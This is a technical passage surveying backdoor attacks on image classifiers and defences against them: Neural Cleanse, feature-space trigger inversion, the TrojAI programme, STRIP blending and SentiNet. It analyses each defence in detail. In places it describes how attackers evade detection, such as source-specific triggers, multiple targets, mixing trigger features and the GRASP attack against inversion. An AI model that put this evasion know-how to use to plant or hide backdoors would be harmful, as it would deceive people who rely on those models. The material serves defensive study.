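A clean-label attack can defeat spectral signatures. Saha and colleagues tested the defence against their hidden-trigger attack, whose training images never show the stamp. They applied it to the class they knew was poisoned and let it flag 135 images, though only 100 were poisoned. It found none of the 100 in most of their experiments, and about half of them in one. Choosing 135 images at random would have caught about 15. The poisoned images must therefore have been closer to the average than most clean ones, at least along the direction that the method checks. The researchers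 had also seen little separation between poisoned and clean images when they plotted the features.

Both methods also need the poisoned training set, so they are no help to someone who only downloads a finished model.

### Backdoor directions in vision transformers

Vision transformers make it harder to look for individual neurons. Each patch of the image, and the class token, has a vector that every layer reads and adds to, and features in this running total need not line up with single neurons. Karayalçin and colleagues therefore looked in 2026 for a direction, a particular combination of many neurons. They took pairs of images that were identical except for the trigger and averaged the difference in activation at layer l:

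r = average of (h(x′) − h(x))

Here h(x) is the layer's activation for the clean image and h(x′) for the stamped one. Averaging cancels most of what depends on the particular image and leaves what the trigger usually adds. One version of the average uses only the class token, and another uses all tokens together.

A difference in averages might be only a by-product of the trigger, with no effect on the output. Steering tests for an effect by adding r to the activations of a clean image, or subtracting it from those of a stamped image, while the network is running. Adding the all-token version of r sent 93.7% of clean images to the target class, and subtracting it restored the correct class for 53.8% of stamped images. With the class token alone, the figures were 67.6% and 21.3%.

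The second test, weight orthogonalisation, changes the model permanently. They scale r to length 1, call it r̂, and replace each weight matrix W that writes into the running total with

W_new = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

The subtracted part is what W writes along r̂, so the new matrix can write in every direction except that one. If r̂ pointed along the first coordinate, the subtraction would set the first row of W to zero. The same change was made to the initial embedding and to the output matrices of every layer.

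| Dataset | Models | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) | Clean accuracy before (%) | Clean accuracy after (%) | Stamped images classified correctly after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6 | 0.3 | 95.4 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9 | 15.9 | 78.6 | 78.0 | 51.4 |
| TinyImageNet | 8 | 99.0 | 1.3 | 70.7 | 70.4 | 56.4 |
| All | 33 | 97.7 | 6.7 | 82.8 | 82.0 | 64.7 |

Across the 33 models, the ASR fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The change clearly failed only against a pattern blended into whole CIFAR-100 images, where the attack still succeeded 53.9% of the time at a poison rate of 5%. After the change, the models classified only 64.7% of stamped images correctly, which Karayalçin and colleagues attribute at least partly to the trigger distorting the image.

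Small patches support this explanation, since they hide very little of the image. The 33 models exclude any with an ASR below 90%, including all three BadNets models on CIFAR-100. In the BadNets model with a 5% poison rate, orthogonalisation reduced the ASR from 78.7% to 0.0%. The model then classified 80.7% of stamped images correctly, close to the 81.8% for clean images.

#### Static patches and distributed triggers

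Steering at different layers shows how the trigger's signal moves through the network. For static triggers such as the BadNets patch, the all-token direction works from the earliest layers, but the class-token direction works only later. In DeiT-S, a smaller transformer, the class-token direction took effect only in the last few layers. For triggers that slightly change the whole image, and change each image differently, such as the warping attack WaNet, the all-token direction needs a few layers before it works, and the signal reaches the class token around the middle of the network.

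Karayalçin and colleagues explain that each token can detect a slight distortion by itself, while a patch requires a detector that depends on position. A corner stamp changes only the tokens it covers, and attention has to carry that information to the class token. For a patch trigger, steering all tokens in early layers is not strong evidence of an internal trigger feature, because adding the average difference to the corner token so close to the input is nearly the same as pasting the stamp onto the picture. The class-token results and the orthogonalisation are better evidence.

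The late arrival of the patch signal also affects detection. Karayalçin and colleagues tried to find backdoors from the weights alone by checking whether the early layers contribute unusually strongly to the direction that the output layer associates with one class. This method easily detected WaNet and BPP, another subtle attack, but failed completely on patch triggers.

Neither the steering nor the orthogonalisation is a practical defence, because computing r requires stamped images. A defender with an unknown model would have to recover the trigger before making any. Karayalçin and colleagues acknowledge this and present the method as a way to study backdoors.

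### Other patterns that activate the same features

Even a defender who knows the trigger may not be able to remove the backdoor entirely. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), Abad and colleagues argue that training on one trigger creates a region in feature space that many other patterns can reach. Much as Karayalçin and colleagues did, they computed a direction d in convolutional networks by subtracting the average features of clean images from those of stamped images and scaling the result to length 1. In a network whose trigger was a white 3-by-3 corner square, moving the features of clean CIFAR-10 images along d raised the probability of the target class from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the distance to the stamped features, and to nearly 100% at the full distance.

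They then searched for new patterns that would have the same effect. Starting from a clean image, they changed its pixels slightly in many small steps to increase

J(x) = −L(F(x), t) + β (φ(x) · d)

where L is the usual loss for the target class t, φ(x) the features of the altered image, and β the weight given to moving along d. No pixel could change by more than a fixed amount, at most 32 of 255 levels. The result is a faint pattern across the whole picture that looks nothing like a white square.

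These patterns still worked on models that researchers would normally count as repaired. For the white square on CIFAR-10, the ASRs were:

| Repair method | White square after repair (%) | Alternative patterns after repair (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BAN, fine-tuning while disturbing the neurons | 11.7 | 80.9 |
| NAD, fine-tuning to imitate a clean network | 8.9 | 63.4 |

Both repairs cut the white square's success rate to about that of a failed attack, so they worked by the usual test. Abad and colleagues also fine-tuned models on stamped images with correct labels, which stopped the original stamp from working, but the alternative patterns often still worked. Even after fine-tuning on the alternative patterns, a new search on the same network succeeded 97% of the time.

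It is less certain that these patterns use the backdoor. They are made separately for each image, and faint changes of this kind can also push clean models to a chosen wrong class. Abad and colleagues checked that the white square has no effect on clean models, but they give no success rate for the alternative patterns on those models, so we can't tell how much of the 80.9% is due to the backdoor.

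Their region covers all features that the network assigns to the target class, including those of ordinary target images, so its definition doesn't settle the matter. Moving along d is not independent evidence either. They found that the output layer's weights for the target class point strongly along d, so almost any change that makes the network classify an image as the target is likely to move its features that way. A standard attack that ignored d was about as successful and ended up with similar alignment.

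In 2019, Wang and colleagues recovered a small pattern from the Trojan Square model that activated its backdoor but looked different from the attacker's stamp. They then pruned neurons from one layer, starting with those that responded most to the recovered pattern. After they had removed 30% of the layer's neurons, the recovered pattern worked only 10.1% of the time, but the attacker's original stamp still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender who tested only the recovered pattern would have wrongly concluded that the model was clean.

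A low ASR after a repair is therefore evidence only that one particular mark no longer works. To claim that the backdoor is gone, a defender would also have to search for other patterns and show that these patterns succeed no more often than on a comparable network that never had a backdoor. In the final report on TrojAI, Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem and warn that vulnerabilities may remain after a repair.

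## Recovering a trigger from the model by optimisation

Someone who downloads a finished model usually has no stamped images, but can still look for a backdoor by searching for a small pattern that sends many images to one class. This search is called trigger inversion. The best-known method is Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019. The defender needs the model's weights and some correctly labelled clean images, but no knowledge of the trigger or the target class.

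### The smallest change that reaches each class

A photograph of a stop sign has to change a great deal before a clean traffic-sign model classifies it as a speed limit sign, and the change that works for one photograph may not work for another. A backdoor adds a shortcut to the target class. Wang and colleagues describe the trigger as an extra dimension of the input space, along which a small change moves any image into that class, whatever its other features are.

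Let δ_t be the size of the smallest single change that sends images of all other classes to class t, and |T| the size of the attacker's stamp. The stamp is itself a change of this kind, so the smallest one cannot be larger. Wang and colleagues expect that

δ_t ≤ |T| ≪ δ_i for every other class i

The first part is nearly true by definition, but not exactly, because they search for patterns that work on more than 99% of images, while their own traffic-sign stamp worked on 97.4%. The second part is an assumption about clean classes, and most of the method's failures occur where it does not hold.

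To estimate δ_t, Neural Cleanse looks for a mask m and a pattern Δ that

minimise: average of L(F(x′), t) + λ‖m‖₁

As before, x′ is the stamped image and L is the classification loss. The L1 norm, ‖m‖₁, is the sum of the mask's entries, which for an opaque stamp is the number of pixels it covers. During the search the entries can take any value between 0 and 1, so that gradient descent can adjust them gradually. The first term makes the pattern effective and the second keeps it small. Without the second term, the search could return a speed-limit sign that covers the whole image. The penalty pushes every entry down with the same force λ, however small the entry already is, so the entries for pixels that contribute little to the classification shrink to zero. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search to keep the success rate above 99%.

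The defender repeats this search for every class, because she does not know which one the attacker chose. For a face-recognition model with 1,283 people, each search took 14.6 seconds on one graphics card and the whole set took 5.2 hours. For the largest face models, the whole set could take 17 days. Wang and colleagues found that the ranking of classes by norm settles after about ten steps, so they stopped every search early, then finished only the 100 with the smallest norms and 100 random ones to estimate the normal spread. This shorter procedure took 1.3 hours and gave almost the same final score.

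### The anomaly index

Suppose the ten searches for a ten-class model produce masks with these norms:

14.7, 60, 64, 66, 70, 72, 75, 78, 80, 86

The median is 71, halfway between 70 and 72. The distances from the median are 56.3, 11, 7, 5, 1, 1, 4, 7, 9 and 15, and the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation or MAD, is 7. For normally distributed data, 1.4826 times the MAD equals the standard deviation. The anomaly index of the first class is therefore

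56.3 / (1.4826 × 7) ≈ 5.4

This score is well above the threshold of 2, so Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor with that class as the target. The class with norm 60 scores only 1.1. The method ignores unusually large norms because a backdoor makes its target class easier to reach, which makes the norm smaller.

The outlier that the test is meant to find affects the median less than it affects the mean. With the mean and standard deviation, the same class would score about 2.6, because its small norm lowers the mean and increases the standard deviation.

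Wang and colleagues write that an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier, and interpret an index above 3 as a 99.7% probability that the model is infected. These probabilities are too high, because the test picks the smallest of many norms. If the norms of a clean model were independent draws from a normal distribution, each would have a 2.3% chance of falling more than two standard deviations below the centre. At least one norm would fall that low in about 21% of clean models with 10 classes and 63% of those with 43.

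The test also fails when there are very few classes. In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) prove that with two classes the index is always 0.67. The median lies halfway between the two norms, so both norms are the same distance from it. The MAD equals that distance, which makes the index 1/1.4826. Neural Cleanse would therefore classify every two-class model as clean. With three classes the index varies erratically. Norms of 50, 80 and 85 give the first class an index of 4.0, although a clean model could easily have a difference of that size.

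### What the search recovered

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. They backdoored four themselves by stamping a white square on 10% to 20% of the training images. The other two were the Purdue group's Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, whose stamps the attackers had optimised. All six scored above 3, and all the clean counterparts scored below 2. The results were similar when the search used only half of the test images instead of the training set.

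The method identified the target class each time, but in two models it also flagged clean classes. It flagged one in Trojan Square and 23 in the model that recognises 1,283 people, or 1.8% of that model's clean classes. Wang and colleagues respond that these classes are easier to reach, which a user might want to know, and that repairing them lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point.

How closely the recovered pattern matched the attacker's stamp depended on the attack:

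| Model | Norm of attacker's mask | Norm of recovered mask | Overlap of strongest neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 16 | 12.0 | 0.81 |
| German traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 | 0.89 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 | 0.58 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171.1 | 0.78 |
| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311.2 | 0.10 |
| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0.12 |

The last column shows the overlap between the lists of the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that respond most to each pattern. The score is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one list, so identical lists would score 1.

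In the four white-square models, the recovered pattern was in the same place as the original, but some pixels were missing and, on colour images, many were no longer white. This may be partly because the network didn't learn the stamp's exact shape and colour. The penalty on the mask also removes pixels that aren't needed to trigger the backdoor. In the model with 65 people, a pattern with 30% of the original norm was enough to trigger it.

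For the two Purdue models, the recovered patterns differed from the attacker's triggers in position and appearance, and activated mostly different neurons. Wang and colleagues suggest that retraining a network around a few chosen neurons also affects others, so that many patterns besides the attacker's activate the backdoor. The search then finds the smallest of them. The recovered pattern is still enough to detect the backdoor, but it is a poorer guide to the attacker's trigger. Wang and colleagues also tested a filter that blocked any input that strongly activated the recovered pattern's neurons. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, the filter missed fewer than 2% of stamped images in the white-square models, but 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Purdue models.

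### Unlearning with the recovered trigger

A recovered pattern can also serve as training data for a repair. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the clean training images, added the pattern to a fifth of those, kept all the labels correct and trained for one more epoch. (The model with 65 people had so few images that they used all of them.) On traffic signs this comes to about 700 stamped images. The network sees the stamp with many different correct labels, so the stamp stops predicting the target class. The success rates of the attacker's original stamp, in percent, were:

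| Model | Before repair | Clean images only | With recovered trigger | With original trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.9 | 93.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| German traffic signs | 97.4 | 95.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 97.2 | 95.1 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| Faces, 65 people | 97.0 | 93.3 | 6.1 | 1.4 |
| Trojan Square | 99.9 | 10.9 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Trojan Watermark | 97.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In the white-square models, training on clean images alone hardly weakened the backdoor, while unlearning with the recovered trigger reduced the attack success rate to 6.7% or less. The two Purdue models are weaker evidence for unlearning, because one epoch of clean training had already removed most or all of the backdoor. This effect of clean training also explains why unlearning worked on Trojan Square when pruning the neurons of the same recovered pattern had failed.

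Clean accuracy fell most on traffic signs, from 96.5% to 92.9%. Training on clean images alone lowered it further, to 92.0%, so the loss seems to come from the extra training rather than the trigger.

A later comparison, *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023), is much less favourable. It gave several repair methods between 1% and 5% of the training data and stopped each one before clean accuracy fell by more than two points. The patch was a tiny picture of an apple. On CIFAR-10, the attack still succeeded 10% to 13% of the time after unlearning with the recovered trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning with a penalty on large weights did as well or slightly better, at 8% to 13%. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded 62% to 83% of the time after unlearning, compared with 10% to 23% after fine-tuning.

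Lukas and Kerschbaum conclude that the recovered triggers, even those with small norms, were often too unlike the real ones to be useful for repair. Their fine-tuning results also differ sharply from those of Wang and colleagues, whose training on clean data left more than 93% of the attack in place. Wang and colleagues trained for only one epoch, which is a weak test of fine-tuning. Lukas and Kerschbaum trained for longer and tuned every method's settings in advance on a backdoor of their own. The gap on ImageNet is too large to ignore, even though each of their figures comes from only one run.

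### Larger, varying and source-specific triggers

The method relies on a trigger that is small, looks the same in every image and works on every class. An attacker can relax each of these conditions.

A larger stamp raises the bound on δ_t until the target class no longer stands out. On 32-by-32-pixel traffic signs, Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square from 4 by 4 pixels to 16 by 16. Once it was larger than 14 by 14, or 19% of the image, the recovered norm was similar to those of clean classes and the index fell below 2. The size limit depends on how hard the clean classes are to reach. The largest detectable stamp covered 18% of the image on MNIST and 39% for the faces of 1,283 people.

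The method can detect backdoors whose triggers have complicated colours, as long as the colours stay the same from image to image. Wang and colleagues replaced the white square with one of random pixel colours and still detected the backdoor in all four models. The method works less well on triggers that change between images, because it looks for one fixed mask and pattern.

Several triggers with separate targets weaken the outlier test. If three more classes in the invented example had norms of 15, 15.5 and 16 instead of 60, 64 and 66, the median would still be 71, but the MAD would rise to 12 and the index of the first class would fall to 3.2. If a fifth class also had a norm of 16.5 instead of 70, the median would drop to 44.25 and the index to 0.7, because half the classes would be backdoored and a small norm would no longer be unusual.

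In real models the outlier test failed with fewer backdoored classes, probably because their norms were less regular. On traffic signs it became unreliable once more than eight of the 43 classes had triggers. The corresponding limits were three of ten classes on MNIST, 24 of 65 people and 375 of 1,283 people. The search itself still worked, and on traffic signs it recovered the correct trigger for every backdoored class. A cautious defender could therefore skip the outlier test and unlearn the recovered patterns for all classes at once. When Wang and colleagues did this on a traffic-sign model with a trigger for every class, average attack success fell to 2.8%.

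Each run finds only one trigger, so the defender has to repeat the procedure if several triggers share one target. On the traffic-sign model with nine white squares, three rounds of detection and unlearning brought the success rate of every square below 5%.

The bound does not apply to a source-specific rule. If a stamp only turns stop signs into speed limits, its size puts no upper limit on the smallest change that would turn all 42 other kinds of sign into speed limits. The defender therefore has to search each pair of source and target separately, which takes 43 × 42 = 1,806 searches instead of 43. Wang and colleagues did this successfully on MNIST, which has only 90 pairs. They suggest that a divide-and-conquer scheme could reduce the computation for larger models, but they did not test one.

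### When the search stops at the wrong pattern

Optimisation can miss even a small, fixed, universal stamp if it converges on some other pattern. Qiu and colleagues tested this on four networks with 19 to 152 layers. They trained a clean and a backdoored version of each on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs. The trigger was a white square or triangle that covered 3.5% of the image and worked more than 99% of the time.

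Neural Cleanse classified both the clean and the backdoored model correctly in only one of the eight pairs, the 19-layer network on CIFAR-10. In two pairs it flagged both models, and in the other five it flagged neither. The recovered patterns also resembled the stamp less as the networks became deeper. Qiu and colleagues suspect that deeper networks extract more abstract features, which makes it harder to work back to the pixels. The experiment used only one model of each kind, so it cannot give a reliable failure rate, but failing on seven of eight pairs is a poor result for a method designed for this kind of stamp.

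Lukas and Kerschbaum offer a more specific explanation. Even networks without a backdoor are vulnerable to universal adversarial perturbations, patterns that change the classification of most images. Neural Cleanse minimises essentially the same loss as a search for such patterns. In one CIFAR-10 model, the pattern it found for the class "airplane" looked like an aeroplane. Many unrelated patterns can reach a success rate close to 100%, so the optimiser may find one of them and never reach the attacker's stamp.

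Their remedy is to compare two models. The defender first fine-tunes the suspect model on trusted images to weaken any backdoor. She then searches for a pattern that makes the original model output class c but leaves the repaired model correct, by minimising

L(F(x′), c) + L(F_repaired(x′), y)

where y is the true class. A universal perturbation should fool both models, because fine-tuning changes them little in other respects, so the second term penalises it. The planted trigger should fool only the original.

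This calibrated search did better than Neural Cleanse at every poison rate they tried, but it was still far from reliable on CIFAR-10. They measured it by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so that guessing gives 0.5:

| Dataset | Stamped training images | Attack success (%) | AUC of calibrated search |
|---|---|---|---|
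| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 69 | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 99 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 100 | 0.76 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 3 | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 97 | 0.97 |

With five stamped images, the attack already worked most of the time, while detection was barely better than chance. Wang and colleagues stamped at least 10% of the training images, which made their backdoors easier to detect than those of an attacker who stamps only a few.

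The two critiques seem to disagree about large models. Qiu and colleagues found backdoors harder to detect in deeper networks, whereas Lukas and Kerschbaum report that they were easier to detect in larger models, even though the recovered trigger matched the real one less well. However, Lukas and Kerschbaum's comparison changed the dataset as well as the model size. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, which gives an outlier test many more clean norms to compare with, and the attacks on it used many more stamped images. Qiu and colleagues changed the network but kept the dataset the same, so their result is better evidence about depth.

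### Patterns that already work on clean models

Universal perturbations can also make a clean model look backdoored. Every class in a clean model has some pattern that causes images to be classified as that class. These patterns are harmless as long as they are all of similar size, but if one class happens to have a much smaller pattern than the others, it looks like the target of a backdoor.

The TrojAI programme's test teams examined how serious this is. Reese and colleagues describe optimising patches against both clean and backdoored traffic-sign models from the programme's last image-classification round. The teams placed some patches on the sign and others in the top right corner of the background, used three sizes in each position, and repeated every attack five times from different starting points.

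Large patches nearly always worked, even on clean models, probably because they became the main object in the picture. The smallest background patches, 16 pixels wide in 256 by 256 images, usually worked less than 20% of the time. Small patches on the sign, covering 5% to 15% of it like the triggers that TrojAI planted, worked more often on average. Some of these worked on more than 80% of images, but only in backdoored models.

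Many of those patches activated the planted backdoor. When the attack started from a class that had a planted trigger, 73% of the patches led to the same target as that trigger, and most looked similar to it. One small patch had the same effect as a planted colour filter. After the teams set these cases aside, the success rates for clean and backdoored models looked similar, and no small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, compared with almost 100% for the planted triggers.

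The content of the patches also mattered. A patch of plain black or random noise in the background had no effect at any size. A small black patch on the sign occasionally did well, but an optimised one always did better. Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities are a different and weaker class of attack and did not appear to distort the programme's results.

Elsewhere in the same report, however, the team led by Purdue says that natural triggers caused substantial false alarms in TrojAI's second round. Both statements may be correct. Adversarial training teaches a network using deliberately disturbed images. The team says that natural triggers are common in models trained without it, and gives the second round as an example. The models in the patch experiment had adversarial training of varying strength. A gap between 80% and 100% also helps a detector only if it can recover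 the planted trigger accurately. If an imperfect search recovers a pattern that works 60% of the time, the defender cannot tell from that success rate whether someone planted it.

False alarms were uncommon overall. In the five image-classification rounds, 27 of 518 clean test models triggered false alarms in at least half of the teams' best detectors, some of which did not use inversion. In the fourth round, these models tended to have stronger adversarial training than other clean models, which does not fit the Purdue team's explanation very well. The pattern did not appear in every round, and nobody has established its cause.

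The Purdue team developed a check called Ex-Ray to filter out natural triggers. Suppose a scanner finds a pattern that turns class V into class T. Ex-Ray first looks for the smallest set of neurons whose values, when swapped between images of V and T, also swap the classifications. It then does the same for images of V with and without the pattern. If the two sets of neurons largely agree, the pattern works by imitating the natural features of T, and Ex-Ray dismisses it. The check raised the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and that of another scanner, ABS, by 17% to 41%. It could presumably also dismiss a planted trigger that resembles the target class.

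### Searching in feature space

*DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) needs no clean images. It reconstructs substitute images from the model, much as the Purdue attackers did, and then trains one generator network to produce a candidate trigger for any class, which avoids a separate search per class. Its outlier test measures the spread only among norms below the median, because a large norm is not a sign of a backdoor. All the backdoored models scored above 2, whether their triggers were white squares or optimised, and all the clean models scored below 2.

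These methods still look for a fixed pattern of pixels. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, search among the network's features instead. Their method, FeatureRE, splits the network at the last convolutional layer and applies the stamping formula to the features a of a clean image:

a′ = (1 − m) ⊙ a + m ⊙ t

The mask m now selects features instead of pixels, at most about 5% of them, and t holds the values that replace them. This form is based on the observation that triggered images have nearly the same values in a few features, whatever else they show. To make sure that a real change to the image could produce these values, the method also trains a small network that alters the picture slightly, and takes t from the features of the altered pictures. It classifies the model as backdoored if the recovered trigger works on more than 80%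 of images. This fixed threshold avoids the outlier test and its problems with two classes or many targets.

They compared FeatureRE with four earlier methods on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with 20 backdoored and 20 clean models per attack. The share of models that each method classified correctly, in percent, was:

| Attack | ABS | DeepInspect | TABOR | K-Arm | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
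| BadNets patch | 95 | 95 | 93 | 100 | 98 |
| Colour filter | 83 | 60 | 55 | 50 | 93 |
| WaNet, slight warping | 78 | 73 | 50 | 73 | 93 |
| Different pattern for each image | 58 | 55 | 50 | 55 | 95 |

For an ordinary patch, searching in feature space brought no clear benefit. All five methods found at least 18 of the 20 backdoors, and FeatureRE scored 98% rather than 100% because it wrongly flagged one clean model. Feature-space search helped only when the trigger was not a fixed set of pixels. The other methods often did little better than guessing on those triggers.

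These patch results are much better than those of Lukas and Kerschbaum on the same kind of network and dataset. A different poison rate cannot fully explain the gap, because their AUC barely improved once the attack almost always succeeded. The two studies used different patches and search methods, and neither used the other's models.

FeatureRE needs only ten clean images per class, but its detection accuracy dropped with fewer. It found nine of ten all-to-all backdoors because it searches every pair of source and target classes. An attacker who controls training can make it fail more often by mixing the trigger's features with ordinary ones. This reduced FeatureRE's detection accuracy to 65%, but it also lowered the backdoored model's clean accuracy by about seven points.

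### Inversion in the TrojAI programme

In the TrojAI final report of January 2026, Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew larger. They report that much of the work went into making the search faster and restricting the patterns it can return.

K-Arm, which did best on patches in the comparison above, chooses every few steps which class to optimise next, favouring those whose pattern is already small or shrinking quickly. The choice is partly random, so a class that starts badly can still get a turn. In one TrojAI model, the true target class had the smallest pattern after the first round. In another, its pattern was larger than many others until the fifth round, so an early cut-off based only on size could have discarded it. K-Arm reduced scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural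 Cleanse and ABS.

An L1 penalty treats 16 scattered pixels the same as a 4-by-4 square, although attackers nearly always use a connected patch. TopoTrigger, from a team at the research institute SRI, therefore adds a penalty for separate pieces. It also produces several different candidates per model, in case the first is not the planted trigger. It replaces the outlier test with a classifier trained on the colours, shapes and success rates of triggers recovered from known clean and backdoored models. The classifier's accuracy rose by about ten points for every tenfold increase in the number of training models, so the approach suits a programme with thousands of models better than a user with one.

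UNICORN, like FeatureRE, extends the search beyond pixels. It optimises the mask and pattern together with a transformation of the image, so the trigger can be, for example, a fixed pattern in the image's frequencies. Its recovered triggers worked on backdoored models 95.6% of the time, averaged across eight kinds of attack. That figure does not include false alarms on clean models.

Scanning an object detector takes much longer than scanning a classifier, because the defender has to consider every source class, target class and box in the image. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, while TrojAI allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, another method from the Purdue team, runs a few steps on all the boxes and then continues only with those that respond most strongly to the pattern, which cuts the time to a few hundred seconds. It also restricts the mask to polygons, the shape of TrojAI's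 own triggers. On 594 models it was right 94% of the time, compared with 61% for methods adapted from image classifiers. This advantage would probably be smaller against a trigger with a different shape.

The restriction to polygons was a response to attackers who make their triggers more specific. Gradient descent works best when rough copies of the trigger already have some effect, because the optimiser can then approach the real one step by step. Ordinary backdoors usually respond to rough copies, but an attacker can prevent this by training the model on near misses with correct labels, much as TrojAI's trainers did to confine a trigger to one place or colour. For this reason, ODSCAN often recovered triggers that worked only 50% to 70% of the time. Ordinary adversarial patches on clean detectors could exceed 50%, so ODSCAN also compares how confident the detector is in each box.

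A TrojAI team at Indiana University turned the same observation into an attack, GRASP, which changes how quickly the model's output varies around images that carry the trigger. Reese and colleagues report that GRASP evades gradient-based inversion without making the backdoor less effective or easier for other defences to remove. A small, fixed, universal stamp can therefore still be hard to recover if the attacker controls training and expects the defender to search for it.

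## Exposing a stamped input by disturbing or covering it

A defender who cannot tell from the weights whether a model has a backdoor can still check each incoming picture. A working stamp overrides everything else in the picture, while ordinary objects rarely have that much influence on a prediction. Several defences exploit this difference by changing the picture, or sometimes the model, and observing the effect on the output. Unlike trigger inversion, they don't have to search for a pattern for every class, but they can only find a backdoor when someone tries to use it.

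### Blending the picture with others

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, blend the incoming picture with clean pictures and measure how certain the model is about the mixtures. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw N clean pictures at random from a held-out set.
2. Blend the incoming picture with each of them.
3. Run the N mixtures through the model and record the probabilities of all classes.
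4. Compute the entropy of each output and take the average.
5. Flag the picture if the average is below a threshold.

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities. If yᵢ is the probability of class i for mixture n, then

Hₙ = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

H = (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_N) / N

If a model with ten classes gives the target a probability of 0.99 and divides the remaining 0.01 equally among the other nine, the entropy is about 0.11 bits. If it spreads its probability evenly over four classes, the entropy is 2 bits. When the defender averages the entropy over ten mixtures, a stamped picture scores 0.11 if the model gives the target a probability of 0.99 for all ten. A clean picture scores (6 × 2 + 4 × 0.11) / 10 = 1.24 if the model spreads its probability evenly over four classes for six mixtures and is confident in one class for the other four.

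The defender has no stamped pictures to set the threshold with, so she uses clean ones. She computes H for many of them, assumes the values are normally distributed, and decides what share of clean pictures she is willing to reject. For a false rejection rate of 1%, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. In one of the CIFAR-10 models, the mean was 0.97 and the standard deviation 0.30, so the threshold is about 0.27. The stamped picture in the example falls below it, and the clean one is well above.

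Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 stamped pictures per model, with 100 mixtures for each picture. The attacks worked at least 99.8% of the time. The false acceptance rate is the share of stamped pictures that pass the check:

| Dataset | Trigger | False rejection (%) | False acceptance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Square of nine pixels | 3 | 0.75 |
| MNIST | Square of nine pixels | 1 | 1.85 |
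| MNIST | Heart the size of the image | 1 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small patch | 0.5 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Large pattern | 0.5 | 0 |
| German traffic signs | Small patch | 0.5 | 0 |

The paper says that a false rejection rate of 1% always keeps the false acceptance rate below 1%, but it reports a false acceptance rate of 1.85% for the nine-pixel square.

The formula also differs slightly from the idea behind it, which is that the mixtures of a clean picture get many different labels, while those of a stamped picture all get the same one. H averages the uncertainty within each output and does not measure whether the labels agree. Ten mixtures that are assigned to ten different classes, each with a probability of 0.99, also score 0.11 bits. STRIP therefore depends on the blend making the model's outputs uncertain. This may be why it did worst on MNIST, where clean digits averaged only about 0.2 bits.

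### Why the stamp survives the blend

If the two pictures are blended with equal weight, a white square becomes a fainter patch with the second picture showing through, but it stays in the same corner and is usually still brighter than its surroundings. The object in the stamped picture is obscured more than the square because another object now overlaps it.

Invented numbers can illustrate the effect on the class scores. In this example, an object adds 10 to the score of its own class, and the stamp adds 30 to the score of the target. If blending halves every contribution, the target gets 15 and the two objects' classes get 5 each, so the target still wins easily. Without the stamp, the two classes tie at 5, and the model divides its probability between them. Real networks don't halve their scores so neatly, but the example fits the earlier finding that a trigger at 70% of its training intensity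 still worked more than 90% of the time.

STRIP tolerates a fair amount of variation in the trigger. Even when the CIFAR-10 patch was 90% transparent, STRIP missed only 0.1% of stamped pictures at a false rejection rate of 0.5%. With ten different stamps in one model, it did as well or better, whether the stamps shared a target or each had its own.

A Hello Kitty cartoon blended over the whole picture also produced no errors, but this result is less convincing. The lowest entropy of any clean picture was 0.0035, and the highest of any stamped picture was 0.0024. Only a threshold between these two values separates the groups perfectly, and a defender without stamped pictures would not know where to set it.

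Source-specific triggers weaken the signal because the network responds to the stamp only when the picture also has features of a source class. Blending dilutes those features and adds others. Gao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model to classify stamped pictures from seven of the ten classes as "horse". The stamp worked on 98.2% of pictures from those classes, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. Clean and stamped pictures still had different entropy distributions, but the researchers concluded that a defender would need some stamped examples to use the difference.

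Seven source classes out of ten is a mild case, because most of the pictures in the blend also come from source classes. With a single source class, nearly all of them would come from classes where the network was trained to ignore the stamp.

### Finding the region and testing it elsewhere

Another approach is to look for the part of the picture that drives the prediction. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, do this with Grad-CAM, a technique for explaining the predictions of convolutional networks. Let aₖ be the grid of responses of channel k in a late layer, and αₖ the average effect of a small increase in those responses on the score of the predicted class. The heatmap is

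max(0, Σ αₖ aₖ)

SentiNet's heatmap is high wherever channels that favour the predicted class respond strongly. SentiNet keeps the region where the heatmap exceeds 15% of its maximum. In a stamped photograph of a person, this region may include the face as well as the stamp. SentiNet therefore also computes heatmaps for other classes that seem to be present and subtracts the overlap.

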